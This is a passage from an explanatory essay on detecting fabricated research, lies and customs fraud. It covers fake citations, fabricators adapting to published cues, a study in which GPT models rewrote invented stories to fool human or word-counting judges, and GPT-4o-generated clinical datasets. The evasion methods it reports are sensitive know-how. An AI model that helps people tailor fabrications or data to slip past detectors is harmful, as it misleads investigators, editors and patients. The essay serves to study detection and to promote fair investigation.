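Surface cues would have been little help in either study. One invented reference that Naddaf and Quill examine credits a real psychologist and two of her real co-authors with an article on a subject she has published on. The journal exists, the volume fits the year, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The article's digital identifier begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. Each fabricated reference suited the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists.

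As in Badalova and Mayr's test, some genuine references in the *Nature* sample failed the automatic lookup, here because of how the journal had formatted them. Several of the undecided references were to regional journals in languages other than English. The journalists therefore followed the link, searched the web and checked the journal's own archive before calling a reference invalid.

Readers also can't tell from a missing article how the reference came about, or whether the rest of the paper is sound. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of language models as possible causes. According to CIDRAP, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found that a paper in a dental journal cited him for a *Nature* article he had never published. The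 title resembled that of a real preprint of his. One of the dental paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and it had slipped in during drafting, and the journal corrected it to cite the preprint. Such corrections are rare. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

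## Fabricators who know the cues

Most of the tests described so far are public, so fabricators can read about them too. Someone who knows that invented effects tend to be too large can invent smaller ones. Overly large effects then become less common among fabrications, and the likelihood ratio for that cue falls.

Suppose a cue appears in 60% of fabrications and 10% of honest claims, making it six times as common in fabrications. Among 1,000 claims that include 20 fabrications, it flags 12 fabrications and 98 honest claims. Fabricators then learn about the cue and reduce its rate in their claims to 5%, while honest people, who have no reason to think about it, don't change. The cue now flags 1 fabrication and the same 98 honest claims. It is half as common in fabrications as in honest claims, so a claim with the cue is less likely to be a fabrication than a claim without it. An investigator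 might not notice, because the number of flags has only fallen from 110 to 99.

The ratio falls below 1 only if more than about ten in eleven fabricators adapt. If half adapt, the cue still appears in 32.5% of fabrications and the ratio is 3.25. Many fabricators are careless or have never heard of the tests, so an old cue can remain useful for years.

Published signs of machine writing may already have faded in this way. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Authors may have started deleting these words, but newer models may also have used them less.

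### Lies rewritten for a particular judge

A liar who hasn't studied the research can have a language model rewrite a false story. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested this with 243 true personal stories and 262 invented ones. The true stories described a memorable event from the writer's previous six months. For the invented ones, writers read a short summary of someone else's event and made up a story about it. GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the invented stories to seem truthful, while the true ones stayed as they were.

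People who judged truthfulness could not tell the original lies from the true stories (AUC 0.51). After the rewriting, they found the lies slightly more believable than the truth (AUC 0.43). When people rated only how detailed each story was, their ratings had an AUC of 0.58 for the original lies and 0.56 for the rewritten ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a version in which the model added details that nobody could check. They report that readers who rated detail then did no better than chance. But the average ratings in their table imply an AUC of about 0.56 for these readers, not the 0.47 printed beside them, and the results for the two groups of readers seem to have been swapped. If so, the added details did not further reduce these readers' accuracy.

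The clearest results come from a second experiment, in which GPT-4o received a description of what a particular judge relied on. One judge was a group of readers who rated detail, and the other was a simple program that counts words and short phrases and ignores their order. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Judge | Original lies | Lies rewritten to fool readers | Lies rewritten to fool the program |
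|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who rated detail | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Word-counting program | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The program's accuracy fell from 64% to 51% when the rewriting targeted it, but only to 63% when the rewriting targeted readers. Richer description makes a story seem more detailed to readers but leaves most of the words the program counts in place, and changing a few of those words does little to make a story richer. A liar therefore has to know or guess whether a person or a program will judge the story.

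Kleinberg and colleagues trained a language model to spot lies, and it was right 78% of the time on the original stories and 71–77% on the rewritten ones. The rewriting was not designed to fool this model, so the result does not show that it would still work against a liar who was trying to fool it.

The rewriting also introduced a new cue. True stories averaged 311 words, and invented ones averaged 275 before the general rewriting and 206 after it. If lengths follow a bell curve, word count alone would have had an AUC of about 0.60 on the original lies and 0.83 on the rewritten ones, better than any of the judges managed. That advantage would not last long, because liars could correct the length once someone pointed it out, and honest people who use a language model to tidy their stories would show the same change.

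GPT-4o had one attempt at each story and could not see whether it had worked, so a persistent liar might do better. But nobody had warned the readers that some stories might be rewritten lies.

### Customs declarations made to fit Benford's law

Importers pay duty on the value they declare, so a dishonest trader can save money by inventing low values. Customs services can use Benford's law to look for invented figures, but a trader who knows this can choose first digits that follow it. In *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues looked for ways to catch such traders.

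One simulation modeled cheating traders who get the proportions of first digits right but fill in the other digits some other way. With 500 declarations per trader, the usual first-digit test flagged about 1% of the cheats. Its threshold was set to flag 1% of honest traders, so the test's likelihood ratio was about 1.

Their new tests examine digits after the first. Under Benford's law, the second digit is between 0 and 4 in 54.7% of numbers. A trader who spreads the later digits evenly will have about 250 such numbers out of 500, instead of about 274. That difference is only about two standard errors, but the tests also use the digits after the second. Combining two of the tests caught about 55% of these traders while flagging 1% of honest ones. The same combination caught over 99% of traders whose later digits were further from Benford's law, but only 8% of those whose digits were closest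 to it.

Rounding by honest traders can trigger the new tests. If every value had only two significant digits, the combined tests would flag every honest trader, and with three digits they would flag about 2%. Barabesi and colleagues therefore adjust the calculation to the number of digits each trader records.

They applied the tests to two real traders whom investigators in an EU country regarded as suspicious. Both traders' first digits fitted Benford's law well. For Operator A, with 290 distinct values, one of the new tests gave a result that honest data would produce less than once in 10,000. For Operator B, with 2,298 distinct values, the combined tests gave results that honest data would produce three or four times in 1,000.

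Operator B traded so few kinds of goods that there was little reason to expect its figures to follow Benford's law. Barabesi and colleagues therefore find the good fit of the first digits puzzling. But the narrow range of goods also weakens the case against Operator B, because the later digits of honest figures need not follow the law either. Cerioli, Barabesi and colleagues had warned in *Newcomb–Benford law and the detection of frauds in international trade* (2018) that no general theory can specify exactly when genuine data will follow it. Barabesi's team leaves it to the authorities to establish whether either trader cheated, and claims only to show where customs officers should look harder.

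*Statistical Detection of Adversarial Compliance With Benford's Law* (2026) makes the new tests public too, so traders could learn to imitate the later digits as well.

### When a cue fails without an adversary

A cue can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it, simply because it doesn't suit the material. The detail rule had an AUC of only 0.58 on the personal stories even before GPT-4-turbo altered them, compared with more than 0.7 on students' statements about their time on campus.

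Velutharambath, Klinger and Sassenberg (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, found a more complete failure. They asked people in Germany and Britain to choose a statement they firmly believed, such as "camels store fat in their humps". Each person then wrote one short argument for the statement and one for its opposite. This produced 968 German texts and 804 English ones, half of them insincere. Someone with a false belief had to argue insincerely for the truth, so a program could not identify the insincere texts just by checking facts.

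Velutharambath and colleagues trained the same kinds of program on these texts and on four older English collections of honest and deceptive writing:

| Type of program | Accuracy on older collections | Accuracy on new English texts | Accuracy on new German texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 67–83% | 48% | 46% |
| Programs using features such as pronouns and emotional words | 55–74% | 50–52% | 50–54% |

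Each program was trained from scratch on each collection, so the failure did not come from applying old rules to new material. The new texts apparently contained almost nothing for the programs to learn, since none of the features had a statistically significant correlation with lying. In the older collections the correlations were weak, and some changed direction from one collection to another. A high score for "authentic" language was a sign of honesty in opinions about controversial subjects but of lying in people's plans for the coming week.

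GPT-4o-mini, with no special training for the task, flagged 12% of the insincere English texts and 13% of the sincere ones. On an older collection of everyday statements, it flagged 29% of the lies and 2% of the truths, presumably because some of those lies contradicted facts it had learned. That explanation fits the finding that doctors were better than laypeople at spotting false medical answers.

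Arguing for the other side may be closer to a debating exercise than to lying, since the participants did it at the researchers' request and had little to lose. Velutharambath and colleagues also suspect that persuasive writing hides the usual traces. The study is therefore weak evidence about lies in a police interview. Its results still make it risky to assume that a program with 83% accuracy on one collection will be useful on another. TAB-AUDIT's poorer results on papers by GPT-5.2 are a similar case, since that model was not trying to avoid detection. Huang and colleagues note that detectors of machine-written text also tend to get worse on new kinds of material and after human editing.

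### Matching everything at once

A fabricator who passes one test may still fail another. To look real, an invented clinical trial needs realistic scatter, the right relations between variables, totals that add up and outside records that agree with it. Fixing one of these can spoil another. In the insurer's mileage data, adding random numbers disguised the copied records but removed the round numbers that honest drivers write.

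Suppose a fabricator has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests. The chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the tests together catch 67% of fabrications, compared with 20% for one test. But if each test wrongly flags 5% of honest datasets, 23% of honest datasets will fail at least one of the five. Failing at least one test then has a likelihood ratio of only 3, compared with 4 for failing one test used alone. Failing at least two is much stronger evidence, because 26% of fabrications do so compared with 2.3% of honest datasets, a ratio of about 12.

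This defence was stronger when people had to make up numbers by hand. A program that simulates patients one at a time produces scatter, correlations and correct arithmetic together, if its author knows roughly what the data should look like. Writing such a program used to take statistical skill, but a language model can now do it on request.

The best evidence on how well fabricators can avoid known cues comes from the clinical datasets that Taloni and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. The first versions failed 34% of the forensic tests, with faults such as miscalculated ages, and the team used those results to write instructions meant to prevent such faults in the refined versions. Eight of the 12 refined datasets still contained something suspicious. The other four might have failed a test that the team had not prepared for.

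But a fabricator needs only one convincing dataset, and the team did this work in November 2024. Current models write much better code.

Knowledge of the subject can still expose data that look right statistically. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes electrical measurements that a language model invented. The noise was close to a bell curve and voltage rose with current, as in a real experiment, but the data broke the laws of physics. A huge number of datasets share the same averages and correlations, but only a tiny fraction could have come from a real device. But a fabricator who knows the relevant law can simulate data that obey it.

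Convincing data are easier to fabricate in some fields than in others. According to *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026), a paper on quantum devices typically shows 5 to 10 datasets out of hundreds or thousands, and physicists often pick ones that simple models can fit. Genuine published data are therefore already unusually tidy, and a fabricator has to imitate only a few clean examples. Statistical tests will probably not be enough, according to the paper, which recommends that researchers share all their original data, code and sample preparation details.

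The argument that nobody can match everything therefore holds much better for outside records than for the numbers themselves. A fabricator can use simulation code to make a spreadsheet consistent with itself and with published averages, but not to put a patient into a hospital's appointment system or a payment into a supplier's accounts. Fabricators can also forge documents they supply themselves, as Relotius did with an email, so an investigator needs records that somebody else holds.

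### What a flag can justify

How strong a flag must be depends on what the investigator plans to do about it. Suppose that accusing an honest researcher is nine times as bad as letting a fabricator go. An accusation then makes sense only if the probability of fabrication is above 90%. At a base rate of 2%, the flag would need a likelihood ratio above 441, which is more than four times the highest that Scancar and colleagues measured for their paper-mill detector.

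Asking an honest researcher for data does much less harm than accusing them of fraud. If asking an honest researcher is a twentieth as bad as letting a fabricator go, and the request would expose a fabricator, it is worth making once the probability of fabrication reaches about 5%. Reaching that probability takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which several of the cues in research fraud provide. A test can therefore justify a request for data even when it is far too weak to support an accusation.

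Automated systems make this distinction easy to overlook because they can issue thousands of flags without anyone asking a question. Velutharambath and colleagues urge "extreme caution" about deploying programs said to detect deception. If fabricators have adapted to a cue, nearly everyone flagged for it will be honest, and may not know what they are accused of.

A fair investigator tells the researcher which feature raised the question and asks for records that honest work should have produced. A researcher who cannot supply them may have lost the files or promised participants confidentiality, so missing records are also only weak evidence of fabrication. If the researcher supplies the records and an independent source confirms them, the investigator should drop the suspicion.

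Readers can also stop relying on a claim without deciding whether anyone lied. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) describes work by Gibson and colleagues on two public datasets, about stroke and diabetes, that many researchers have used to build models for predicting illness. Gibson and colleagues wrote that the authenticity of both "could not be verified" and that they were probably simulated or fabricated. That is reason enough not to use the datasets in decisions about patients, even if nobody learns who made them or why. A hospital board can similarly leave the 50% saving out of next year's budget, without accusing the manager of lying, until it has seen the invoices and checked some with the suppliers.
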